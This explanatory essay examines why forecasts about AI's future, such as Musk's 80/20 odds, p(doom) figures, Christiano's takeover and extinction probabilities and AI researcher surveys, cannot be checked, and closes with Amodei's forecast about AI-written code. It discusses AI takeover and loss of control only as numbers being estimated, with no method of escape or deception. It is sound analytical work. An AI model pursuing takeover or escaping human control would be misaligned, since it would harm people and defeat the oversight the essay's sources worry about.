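# Vague and unfalsifiable predictions about how AI will turn out

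## What is needed to check a probability forecast

A probability forecast is a claim about how likely a particular outcome is, such as an 80 percent chance of rain tomorrow. Researchers, executives and politicians now make such forecasts about artificial intelligence as a whole, giving one percentage for a future that AI improves and another for a disaster (nicknamed p(doom)). Many of these forecasts cannot be checked, for reasons that differ from case to case and that people often confuse with one another.

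Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, gave a probability forecast for AI in an episode of *The Joe Rogan Experience* released on 28 February 2025. Rogan asked him whether AI, "if harnessed correctly", could solve engineering problems such as heat shields, and whether there was "potential for a net benefit". According to Sportskeeda, Musk put "the probability of the [good] outcome" at 80 percent and added, "Only 20% chance of annihilation." The square brackets are Sportskeeda's, so "good" may be an editor's word. *Joe Rogan #2281 (2025)*, a page on the fan site Musk Wiki that draws on a third-party transcript, also gives the 20 percent figure and quotes Musk as saying "I think the most likely outcome is awesome" and "It's not going to be something in the middle."

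Musk had given the estimate before and has given it since. Business Insider's *Elon Musk explains his 80/20 prediction for what AI means for humans* (2024) covered his appearance on the All-In podcast, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance that AI*, reported a version from an investment summit in Riyadh. Singju Post (2025) transcribed his interview with Senator Ted Cruz, and PolitiQuote's *Elon Musk* has an unchecked machine transcript of his talk at X Takeover 2025. 陈 (2026), in *央视财经专访埃隆·马斯克，完整视频来了！*, gives the latest version, in Chinese, from an interview with the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV.

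| Occasion | Good outcome | Bad outcome | Deadline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-In, September 2024 | about 80%: "immense prosperity" | 20%: "human annihilation" | none reported | Business Insider |
| Riyadh, October 2024 | "most likely going to be great" | 10% to 20%: "it goes bad" | none reported | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Rogan, February 2025 | 80%: "[good] outcome" | 20%: "annihilation" | none reported | Sportskeeda |
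| Cruz, March 2025 | 80%: "extreme prosperity for all" | "maybe 10%": killer robots annihilate humanity | about ten years, for the robots only | Singju Post |
| X Takeover 2025 | "80%, maybe 90%": "awesome" | 10%: "not awesome situation like Terminator" | none reported | PolitiQuote |
| CCTV, September 2026 | 90%: a prosperous, happy future | 10%: the risk of being replaced | none of its own | 陈 |

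Elon Musk sometimes leaves out the number. In July 2025, he thought AI would "most likely" be good for mankind, according to Hetzner (2025) in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*.

Only the Cruz interview version of Musk's forecast has a date, and it applies to the disaster. Cruz asked how real the prospect was of "killer robots annihilating humanity", and then asked for a time frame. Singju Post's transcript gives Musk's answers as "Likely, maybe 10%" and "Actually 10 years". A second transcript, Metacast's *Complete Interview-A Sit Down w Elon Musk at the WH*, gives the time frame as "Fat ten years". Both time frames look like mishearings of "five to ten years". Creepy Catalog's *Ted Cruz Went on ‘The View’ and Said Elon Musk Told Him* (2026) reports roughly that time frame, and gives the odds as "20% likely. Maybe 10%". Cruz gave the odds as 10 to 20 percent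 when he retold the story in September 2026, according to TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026). Nobody asked Musk for a date for the prosperity he put at 80 percent, and he didn't give one.

The record doesn't show whether Elon Musk's move from 80 to 90 percent reflects growing optimism. Ninety was already the top of his range in 2025. In July 2026 Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, asked him directly whether he still saw a 10 to 20 percent chance that killer robots would end humanity. In a machine transcript of The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), he answers by talking about the heat death of the universe, having said a little earlier that the risk is "not zero". IBTimes UK's *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'* (2026) attached the old estimate to that "not zero", although only the interviewer had mentioned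 the figure in the exchange. Musk later told CCTV there was a 10 percent risk of being replaced. Whether that is more hopeful than a 20 percent risk of annihilation depends on what replacement involves, which the interview doesn't explain.

### What a rain forecast has

Suppose a meteorologist gives an 80 percent probability that at least one millimetre of rain will fall into the gauge at the city's airport between noon and midnight tomorrow. That number is her credence, or degree of belief in the claim, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Musk's 80 percent is a credence too. The most obvious difference is that she can count what happened on thousands of earlier days with similar pressure and cloud, while he has no comparable record. Alexei Lukatsky, a security consultant, made this point when he commented on Musk's figures for RTVI's *«А как быть с дефицитом ресурсов?»*.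 He said there is no set of a hundred earlier civilisations that built artificial general intelligence (AI with human-level ability across all kinds of task), 17 of which perished. He called the 10 to 20 percent an expert's subjective probability.

A subjective probability can still be checked, because testing a number doesn't depend on how someone arrived at it. If a farmer forecasts rain from the ache in his knee, his neighbours can find out over a wet season how accurate his forecasts are.

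Testing a probability forecast, such as an 80 percent chance of rain at an airport, requires four things. The first is a defined outcome. If the forecast is for at least one millimetre in the airport's gauge, half a millimetre of drizzle doesn't count. The second is a deadline, because without one a forecaster whose event has not happened can always reply that it still may. The third is a judge with a source of facts that both sides accepted beforehand, in this case the airport's own readings, so that neither the forecaster nor a critic decides afterwards what happened. The fourth is enough comparable forecasts. A single dry afternoon after an 80 percent forecast proves very little, since the forecaster expected about one in five such afternoons to be dry.

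Resolution criteria are the written rules that specify a question's outcome, deadline and judge. Resolving a question means applying those rules and declaring the answer. A question is resolvable if an agreed judge can settle it from observable facts by a set date. Scoring means grading a forecast by comparing the stated probability with what happened. Calibration means that stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a meteorologist is well calibrated, it rains on about 80 of every 100 days to which she gives an 80 percent chance of rain.

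Some of Musk's forecasts come close to this standard. He told Cruz that in five years half of all miles driven would probably be autonomous, and he told CCTV that the world would have a billion humanoid robots in ten years at the latest. Someone would still have to decide which countries' roads count, how much human supervision an autonomous car may need, and whether a machine with two arms and wheels is humanoid. People with opposite hopes for Tesla could probably agree on such rules quickly, but they would each write different rules for what counts as "awesome".

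### The clairvoyance test

Decision analysis, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty, has a quick test of whether an outcome is definite enough, called the clarity test or the clairvoyance test. SDG's *The Clarity Test*, a consultancy's page in honour of Ronald Howard, credits him with naming the discipline in 1964. The test uses an imaginary clairvoyant who sees the whole future in full detail but has no opinions and will not guess at anyone's meaning. An outcome passes if she can say yes or no at once, without asking what the questioner means. The rain forecast passes because she can read the level off the gauge at midnight.

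The clairvoyant can't judge whether Musk's answer to Rogan came true without knowing what "good" means. Suppose she sees a 2045 with excellent medicine, cheap energy and a third of adults out of work against their will. If "good" means a "net benefit", as in Rogan's question, she could perhaps say yes, once someone told her how to weigh the medicine against the unemployment. On All-In, the standard was a world in which "everyone can have everything they want", which this 2045 doesn't meet. The Cruz version, "extreme prosperity for all", fails if one country stays poor.

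The word "outcome" suggests a final state, but someone checking the forecast sees only one year after another. A prosperous half-century followed by a catastrophe in 2090 could count as either a good or a bad outcome. Musk's reply to Minton Beddoes shows, perhaps by accident, why the forecast needs a deadline. If the universe ends in cold and darkness and no date limits the question, annihilation is close to certain and the 20 percent is far too low.

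"Annihilation" is the most definite word in the statement, but the clairvoyant would still want to know whether the word applies if a few thousand people survive, and whether AI has to be the cause. She would also want to know whether Musk was answering under the condition in Rogan's question, "if harnessed correctly". If he was, his 80 percent covers only the futures in which people harness AI correctly, and he gave no number for the rest.

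She doesn't have to do anything with the percentages themselves. She knows what will happen, but she has no view on whether 80% was a sensible probability to assign beforehand.

The two probabilities also add up to 100 percent, which would be correct only if every possible future were either good or an annihilation. Musk himself has described futures that are neither. In the same conversation with Rogan, he worried about an all-powerful and "super oppressive" AI, which he called "a miserable outcome" and which people would have to survive to experience. He told The Economist that a massive pandemic or a third world war could derail the age of abundance, neither of which would necessarily kill everyone. Business Insider's account of All-In attaches the 20 percent to "human annihilation" in one paragraph and to a "crisis of meaning" among people with nothing left to do in another. In the Cruz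 interview, the struggle for fulfilment is instead part of the good outcome, as the main challenge of a world in which goods and services cost almost nothing.

A defender of Musk could reply that "annihilation" was shorthand. Musk also told Rogan that the future would be "either super awesome or super bad", and if the 20 percent covers everything super bad, it includes the oppressive AI and the probabilities add up to 100 percent. But then the 20 percent is no longer a probability of human extinction, though many people have repeated it as one. The total also depends on a second forecast, that nothing between the two extremes will happen, which Musk made without expressing any doubt.

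People who retell the estimate keep the numbers but describe the outcomes in their own terms. On a later episode, according to Sportskeeda, Rogan gave a 20 percent chance that "everything goes sideways" and an 80 percent chance of "an overall net good for humanity". Life.ru's *Личный R2-D2 вместо восстания машин* (2026) turned the CCTV version into a favourable and a negative scenario.

### Three separate faults

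An outcome is undefined if the clairvoyant would have to ask what it means before saying whether it happened. This can be a forecast's only fault. Suppose a commentator announces on the first of every month an 80 percent chance of an impressive AI release before the month ends. Each forecast's deadline is at most a month away, and ten years would yield 120 forecasts, enough for a rough check of calibration. But the commentator and his critics can disagree every month about whether a release was "impressive", so no count of how often the outcome occurred will satisfy both.

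An outcome can be perfectly definite and still be impossible to observe in time to score the forecast. Suppose an astronomer gives each of a thousand planets around distant stars an 80 percent probability of having liquid water on its surface today. The clairvoyant could check every planet, but nobody else can if no instrument will settle the matter within the lifetime of the astronomer or her grandchildren.

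The remaining problem is that a single event says little about whether a probability was right. Musk told Cruz that 2029 was the earliest year in which a human might set foot on Mars. Suppose someone gives an 80 percent chance of a landing by the end of that year. Everyone will know the outcome on 1 January 2030. If no one has landed, the forecaster can fairly reply that she gave that a one in five chance. If someone has, a rival who said 60 percent also thought a landing more likely than not. The outcome favours one number over the other, but only slightly, and a first landing can't be repeated to compare the two forecasts further.

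These faults need different remedies, and fixing one can leave the others. In September 2026 a departing safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" in the next ten years at more than 10 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Without the hedge "could", this forecast has a definite outcome and a deadline, so the clairvoyant could say whether it will come true. But if it did, nobody would be left to record the result, and if it didn't, that would be little evidence for choosing between 10 percent and 2 percent. Musk's 80/20 has all three faults, so defining "good" and "annihilation" precisely enough for the clairvoyant would still leave it with the two that the researcher's forecast has.

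## Outcome words without a fixed meaning

A person who puts a probability on "doom" or a "good future" can leave the outcome undefined in more than one way. Often the word has several distinct meanings. One researcher uses "doom" to mean the death of every human being, while another uses it to mean that people lose control of the world to machines. A listener can resolve this ambiguity by asking which meaning the speaker intends.

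Asking people what they mean by a word helps less when the word is vague, meaning that it has no sharp boundary. Suppose a researcher explains that by "doom" she means the collapse of civilisation. If a third of the world's countries lost their power grids and governments while the rest carried on, she might not know whether to call that a collapse, because she never settled where a collapse begins. She could draw a line now, but that would be a new decision and wouldn't clarify what she meant before.

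"Good" is also hard to define because people dispute the values that determine what counts as good. For example, AI systems might run the world permanently and kindly, while people live long, comfortable lives with no say in anything important. Two observers could agree on every fact about this world and still disagree about whether it is good. Forecasters can state whose values they used to define "good", but defining the word doesn't settle whose values are right.

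### The history and meanings of p(doom)

People who write "p(doom)" borrow the notation of probability theory, in which P(A) is the probability of an event A. A textbook author has to specify A. The programmer Tim Tyler claims to have started using "p(doom)" in about 2009, on the discussion site LessWrong. In a 2010 comment, he used it mockingly to suggest that an organisation seeking donations to save the world might not be the best place to ask about "p(DOOM)". AI safety researchers were using the expression in written debates by late 2021.

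It reached the general public in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began warning publicly about AI. That December, The New York Times called it a "morbid new statistic" (Shendruk, *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Not-Ship newsletter, 2026).

A second wave of attention came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there on alignment (making AI systems act on human values), then put the chance at more than 10 percent. That week, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explained p(doom) to newcomers and warned that some people use the term to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society.

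Writers who define p(doom) disagree about what it means. Shendruk defines it as the probability that AI causes human extinction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) uses it for an existential catastrophe, which usually covers both extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that he was talking about "literally everyone on the planet dying".

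Lists of p(doom) estimates hide these differences. Shendruk's table gives 10 to 25 percent for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and more than 95 percent for the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. A reader can't tell how far apart the two men are without knowing what each was estimating.

### Christiano's separate probabilities

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later led research at the US AI Safety Institute, tried to end this confusion in April 2023 by answering several versions of the question. He separated dying from having a bad future, since AI systems could take over without killing everyone. He also separated deaths in a takeover from deaths with other causes, such as a war fought with new weapons soon after AI had sped up technological change. He defined "powerful AI" as AI good enough to make human labour obsolete.

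| Outcome | Christiano's probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover, in total | 22% |
| Takeover by AI systems that humans built | 15% |
| Takeover later on, by systems that AI built | 7% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, in total | 20% |
| Most humans die because of a takeover | 11% |
| Most humans die for other reasons | 9% |
| Humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

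The 46 percent is the sum of the 22 percent for takeover, the 9 percent for mass death without one, and 15 percent for other permanent mistakes, such as a lasting dystopia or unwise commitments. Christiano could have given 20, 22 or 46 percent as his p(doom) without changing any of his estimates. He added that his numbers shift from day to day and that readers should treat them as having half a significant figure.

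Even this list doesn't contain a probability of extinction. "Most humans die" would be true if two billion people survived, yet Christiano himself calls the 9 percent an "additional extinction probability" when he adds up the total. The takeover figure covers worlds governed by AI systems that don't share human values or care much about helping people, and he wrote that such a world might not be objectively terrible.

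Christiano had distinguished loss of control from extinction, but a single p(doom) of 50 percent has still circulated under his name. In September 2026 he spoke of a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. The headline refers to extinction, although the quoted words refer to loss of control.

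### Five futures and the probability of a good one

Suppose a forecaster divides everything that could happen by 2100 into five futures and gives each a probability.

| Future | Probability |
|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% |
| Permanent rule by AI, with people alive | 15% |
| A world much like today's | 25% |
| Great wealth under bad government | 20% |
| Broad flourishing | 35% |

The probabilities add up to 100 percent, and each future is clear enough for this example. A journalist asks the forecaster for the probability of a good future. If only broad flourishing is good, the answer is 35 percent. If great wealth makes up for bad government, it's 55 percent. If a world much like today's also counts as good, it's 80 percent. The forecaster can give any of these answers honestly, and her beliefs are the same in all three cases.

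These answers also assume that wealth under bad government is better than the world of today. Someone who cares more about liberty than about wealth would rank today's world second, after flourishing, and adding those two gives 60 percent. The probability of "doom" also depends on which outcomes the word covers. It is 5 percent if doom means extinction, 20 percent if it includes permanent rule by AI, and 40 percent if it also includes bad government, which it might if nobody could ever remove that government.

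A probability for a vague claim is therefore at best a range. Each definition of "good" that a competent speaker could use without misusing the word gives the claim "the future will be good" a probability, and the range runs from the lowest of these probabilities to the highest. In the example, it runs from 35 to 80 percent. Its width, 45 points, is the probability of the borderline futures, which are good under the most generous definition but not under the strictest (25 percent for a world like today's plus 20 percent for wealth under bad government).

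The qualifier "at best" is needed because the ends of the range are imprecise too. Competent speakers may disagree about which definitions are admissible. Some may accept one that counts comfortable lives under AI rule as good, for instance, which would raise the upper end to 95 percent. The forecaster may also be unsure of the five numbers she started with.

She could combine her estimates into one number by weighting the definitions. If she gives half the weight to the strict definition, 30 percent to the middle one and 20 percent to the generous one, the average is 0.5 × 35 + 0.3 × 55 + 0.2 × 80 = 50 percent. This makes sense for an ambiguous word, when a listener is guessing which of several meanings the speaker intended and could in principle find out. But if the word is vague, the speaker may not have intended any one of these definitions. The 50 percent then mixes uncertainty about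 the future with indecision about what the word means, and no event in 2100 will show that the weights were right.

### How the meaning changes in retelling

In September 2025, Axios chief executive Jim VandeHei asked Amodei on stage for his p(doom). According to Axios' *Amodei on AI*, Amodei replied that he hated the term and gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go "really, really well". He didn't name an event or a date in the remarks Axios quotes.

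A year later, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, published *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The paper links to the Axios article and gives Amodei's estimate as a 25 percent chance of "human extinction within the next few decades". The quotation in Axios mentions neither extinction nor the next few decades.

The Institute had some excuse, because Amodei was answering a question about p(doom), which Axios describes as the chance that AI "destroys humanity". But his two numbers add up to 100 percent, as Musk's do, so "really, really badly" can mean extinction alone only if every future without extinction goes really, really well. He more likely meant a wide range of bad futures, in which case his probability of extinction is below 25 percent, but he didn't say how far below.

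The change affects the Institute's argument that forecasts "vary wildly". Its post compares Amodei's 25 percent with its expert panel's 2 percent for an AI-related catastrophe by 2050. The post defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least a tenth of the world's population. Some of the gap may be real disagreement, but some may come from comparing different events over different periods. Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, made a smaller change of the same kind when she quoted Amodei on the future and added "our existence" in brackets to explain the word "future".

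Restatements of Hubinger's forecast changed its date. Shendruk quotes his post on X: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." A few lines later, she restates it as a more than 10 percent chance that AI destroys us "by 2030". The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) has "within the next decade" in its body and "this decade" in the summary at the top. Coxon's warning about "the end of the decade" was in the news at the same time, which may explain the mix-up.

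"The next decade" most naturally means the ten years to September 2036. If the risk is the same every year, a 10 percent risk over those ten years means a risk of between 4 and 5 percent by the end of 2030. If the risk is already 10 percent by the end of 2030, it reaches about 22 percent over the full ten years. Hubinger may well think that the danger rises as AI improves, in which case even less of his 10 percent would fall by the end of 2030.

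Other retellings removed the "more than" or added a condition. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) gives 10 percent in its headline and adds "without proper safeguards" in its description. Hubinger may have written that elsewhere, but it isn't in the two sentences that Shendruk quotes. Like Rogan's "if harnessed correctly", the condition would make the number apply only to some futures.

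### How survey wording moves the numbers

Surveys should do better than interviews, since every respondent reads the same words. The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group that polled AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In one question, respondents assume that machines able to outperform humans at every task will exist at some point, and divide 100 percent among five kinds of long-run impact. Manifold, a site where users bet on forecasts, reproduces the scale on its page *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*. The five options are "Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)", "On balance good", "More or less neutral", "On balance bad" and "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

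Unlike Musk's "good", the scale separates a decent future from a wonderful one. In an earlier survey that *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) cites, the median answers on such a scale were 20 percent for extremely good, 25 for good, 10 for bad and 5 for extremely bad. A journalist could report the chance of a "good future" as 20 percent, or as about 45 percent by adding the top two medians (a rough sum, since medians don't add exactly). Combining the bottom categories also loses information. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) summarises its expert survey as about a one in three chance that the development turns out "bad" or "extremely bad", which doesn't show how much of that third is extinction.

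The labels on the scale are still vague. An example after "e.g." doesn't set a threshold, so each respondent must decide whether a lasting dictatorship is extremely bad or only bad on balance.

AI Impacts also asks about extinction directly, in three versions that it assigns at random. In the general version, respondents estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent for the 2023 answers. The second version adds a limit of one hundred years, and its median was also 5 percent. The third covers extinction or disempowerment that results from human inability to control advanced AI, and its median was 10 percent.

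That last result is odd because a narrower event can't be more probable than the general one that includes it. If people die out because they can't control advanced AI, then AI advances have caused their extinction. Yet the median estimate was twice as high among researchers who read the narrower description, probably because naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine.

AI Impacts draws a more favourable conclusion from the same data in its *FAQ*. It notes that the median was 5 or 10 percent for all four wordings, counting the bottom step of the five-step scale as one of them. AI Impacts is right that no wording made the median respondent dismiss the risk or expect the worst. But whether a journalist's headline figure is 5 or 10 percent depends on which wording the journalist picks.

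Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the framing of the extinction question. AI Impacts replies that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median answer as everyone else, 5 percent. This answers the suspicion that worried people dominated the survey, but it does less to show that respondents understood "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" in the same way.

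AI Impacts ran the newest edition of its survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, 1,580 researchers remained in the analysis after screening. Their mean answer to the general extinction question was 18.3 percent and their median was 10 percent. The median had doubled in a year, and wording is unlikely to be the cause, since AI Impacts keeps its questions almost identical between editions. Answers to a question with a vague outcome can still show a change of opinion if people keep reading the question the same way. But the doubling is no bigger than the difference between answers to two wordings in the 2023 edition.

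In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania describes a survey from December 2024, apparently the same one, in which a quarter of respondents put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1 percent or less and a quarter put it at 25 percent or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. Some of the spread could also come from respondents who expect the same future but disagree about whether it counts as extreme disempowerment.

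Wording has a much larger effect on answers to questions about dates. AI Impacts asks some researchers when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and others when machines could take over every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the medians in the 2023 survey were more than 69 years apart. In the newest edition they were 2042 and 2098. The dates ought to be close, since an occupation is made up of tasks, and Portfolio reports that the survey team aren't sure why they differ.

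Comparisons between different surveys are harder to interpret. The organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard adapted the general extinction question for their audience and got a mean of 50.5 percent, about three times the researchers' 16.2 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists several possible reasons for the difference. The organisers had added a remark in brackets about "unimpeded" AI development and had people tick a range instead of filling in a blank. The audience had also chosen to attend, and more than two years had passed between the surveys. These data don't show how much the wording contributed.

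### When "catastrophic" covers a hundred billion dollars

A clear threshold removes much of the vagueness, but readers may not notice where the threshold is. Researchers at MIT asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk using the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent probability of causing catastrophic harm within five years if organisations and governments carry on as they are. A reader who misses the threshold for "catastrophic" could think that each of those 18 risks has at least a 10 percent chance of ending the world.

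MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* says that "catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms or of privacy. The study's paper, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists the thresholds for deaths and money in its highlights. A million deaths would be one of the worst disasters of the century, but it's about one person in 8,300 worldwide. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage, and people don't generally call it an existential catastrophe.

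The intangible harms are as vague as the original term "doom". Two experts who expected the same political events over five years could disagree about whether democratic norms had collapsed. Since any of the three kinds of harm would satisfy the forecast, it is only as definite as the vaguest of them.

Thresholds that combine deaths and money also involve a value judgment. The MIT examples put $100 billion in the same category as a million deaths, or $100,000 per life. One of the Forecasting Research Institute's thresholds for harm from AI treats 100,000 deaths as equivalent to $220 billion, or $2.2 million per life. The MIT researchers offered their figures as examples and may not have meant to put a dollar value on a life. Still, a forecast using their figures would count many financial losses as catastrophic that would be far too small under the Institute's ratio.

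### Vague words about likelihood

The predictions so far have given a numerical likelihood for an unclear outcome. The classic case of the opposite fault, a clear outcome with a vague likelihood, comes from the Central Intelligence Agency. In March 1951 its analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a historian who had helped to prepare the estimate, recalled in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent replied that his own odds were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was shaken, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean considerably lower odds.

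Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the sentence with him what odds they'd had in mind. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20. They had all approved the same wording, which hid their disagreement about whether an attack was likely. Kent proposed fixing a range for each phrase, so that "probable", for example, would mean 75 percent, give or take about 12.

Kent's table suits a forecast like the one on Yugoslavia, which had a fairly definite event and a deadline. In forecasts about AI, the vague part is mostly the outcome. The table doesn't help with "a 25 percent chance that things go really badly", because the probability is already a number.

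Some people avoid numbers by describing the risk as "not zero". Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, used the phrase when Royle asked her about human extinction, and added that anything beyond it would be "just me guessing". Her reason is honest, but the phrase rules out only a probability of zero. It's true of a one in a billion chance and of a 99 percent chance, so neither survival nor extinction could prove it wrong. Axios used "non-zero" to describe the warnings of September 2026, including Hubinger's, and so replaced his claim of more than 10 percent with one that hardly anybody would deny. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who is sceptical of the danger, told Axios that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", but readers can't turn that into a number without knowing his probability of nuclear war.

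"More than 10 percent" is more informative than "not zero", but it has no upper bound, so Hubinger's estimate is consistent with both 11 percent and 90 percent. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports a similar bound from Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, who gave extinction "at least a 10% chance". A higher lower bound leaves a narrower range. Yudkowsky's "more than 95 percent" leaves a range of five percentage points, compared with ninety for "more than 10 percent".

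Listeners usually take "more than 10" to mean a number not far above 10, as Maxwell's headline writer evidently did, because someone who believed 80 percent probably wouldn't say it that way. A lower bound may be all the speaker needs. If a 10 percent chance of extinction is already intolerable, as Nanda's phrase "ridiculously high" suggests, his argument changes little whether the true figure is 12 or 40. But a lower bound is a problem for anyone who wants to compare forecasters or grade them afterwards, because there's no single number to grade.

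### Whether p(doom) is vaguer than other useful terms

Defenders of p(doom) reply that people use vague terms all the time and understand each other well enough. "I'm worried about AI" is at least as unclear as "my p(doom) is 50 percent", and nobody asks people worried about climate change for resolution criteria. Liron Shapira, who asks the guests on his show *Doom Debates* for their p(doom), concedes that an answer may carry only about one bit of information, roughly whether the guest is between 10 and 90 percent or confidently outside that range, but he thinks that bit is worth having. In a debate about AI policy, the physicist Max Tegmark gave more than 90 percent and the policy analyst Dean Ball less than 0.1 percent, and Shapira found that this difference explained most of their disagreement.

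Critics answer that "I'm worried" is obviously imprecise, so the listener knows to ask for more. "40 percent" looks complete, so two people can compare percentages without noticing that one means extinction and the other means a loss of control. An institute that specializes in careful forecasting restated Amodei's 25 percent as a probability of extinction, which suggests that the critics have a point.

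Every outcome word is somewhat vague, so the useful comparison is how much probability lies in its borderline cases. Most forecasters would give the borderline cases of "human extinction" only a small share of its total probability. Christiano's answer more than doubles, from 20 to 46 percent, when the meaning of "doom" widens from most people dying to an irreversible mess. By this measure, p(doom) is much vaguer than the terms that could replace it. A speaker can be more precise by adding a short clause, such as "by which I mean that everyone dies before 2100".

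In Shapira's example, Tegmark gives a 90 percent chance of doom and Ball gives 0.1 percent. No plausible definition of doom would reconcile those numbers, so the two men really do disagree about the future. But Amodei gives 25 percent and Musk gives 20, and a small change in what either of them means by a bad outcome could reverse the order, so we can't tell from the numbers which of them is more pessimistic.

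## AI forecasts that came due with their terms undefined

Amodei and Musk have also made forecasts about AI whose dates have passed, and people still argue about whether they came true. Some of these disputes arise because the wording was loose enough to fit several different results. In others, the forecast was wrong on every reading its listeners had in mind, and the loose wording only lets its defenders find another one afterwards. A critic can tell these cases apart by listing the plausible readings and checking each against the facts on the due date.

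### Amodei's 90 percent of the code

On 10 March 2025 Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, asked Amodei what AI would do to jobs. Using programming as his example, Amodei described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ..." (transcript, Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

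The number is exact and the deadline is fairly clear, since the six months ended on 10 September 2025. But Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. Commenters in a forum thread headed *Dario Amodei* considered every line written anywhere, the code that large technology companies accept into their products, and "economically useful code". He also didn't say what counts as writing code, such as whether to include a ten-line script that an engineer runs once and deletes. An AI system can produce thousands of such scripts in a day.

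Amodei's twelve-month forecast used the word "may", which committed him to almost nothing. If AI had written just a third of the world's code in March 2026, he could have replied that he had only mentioned a possibility. Newspapers generally dropped the "may" or weakened it to "could".

Measurements of AI's share of code depend heavily on which code the researcher counts. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions and applied it to 80 million contributions on the code-sharing site GitHub. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimated the share at Anthropic about seven months after the forecast, partly from private conversations with employees. At about the same time, The Information asked Anthropic's AI model, Claude, to grade the forecast, and Claude's answer drew on industry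 surveys.

The companies have since published their own figures. Google's chief executive, Pichai, gave its share in *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026), and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave the share of merged code, meaning code added to the company's shared codebase. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) covered 5,682 projects behind the open-source software that other programs rely on most, and counted the contributions whose authors had openly declared AI involvement.

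| Code counted | AI share | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions by US developers on GitHub | 30.1% (estimate) | December 2024 | *Who is using AI to code?* |
| All code | about 40% (estimate) | autumn 2025 | The Information |
| Code that reaches production | 20% to 25% (estimate) | autumn 2025 | The Information |
| New code at Google | 50% | autumn 2025 | Pichai |
| Merged lines at Anthropic | about 50% (estimate) | October 2025 | Redwood Research |
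| New code at Google | 75% | April 2026 | Pichai |
| Merged lines at Anthropic | more than 80% | May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Contributions to critical open-source packages | 5.32% (declared only) | July 2026 | *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* |

The open-source figure is a minimum, since many programmers use AI without saying so. Claude's estimates are rough, and a chatbot's summary of surveys is not a measurement. Still, no company-wide or industry-wide figure in the table reaches 90 percent, even in 2026. The figures nearest the September 2025 deadline are at or below 50 percent.

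### The verdicts on Amodei's forecast

Claude's answer to The Information began "Grade: F (Failed Prediction)". But in September 2025, according to Redwood Research, Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. Soon after, he told Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true "on many teams", though "not uniformly".

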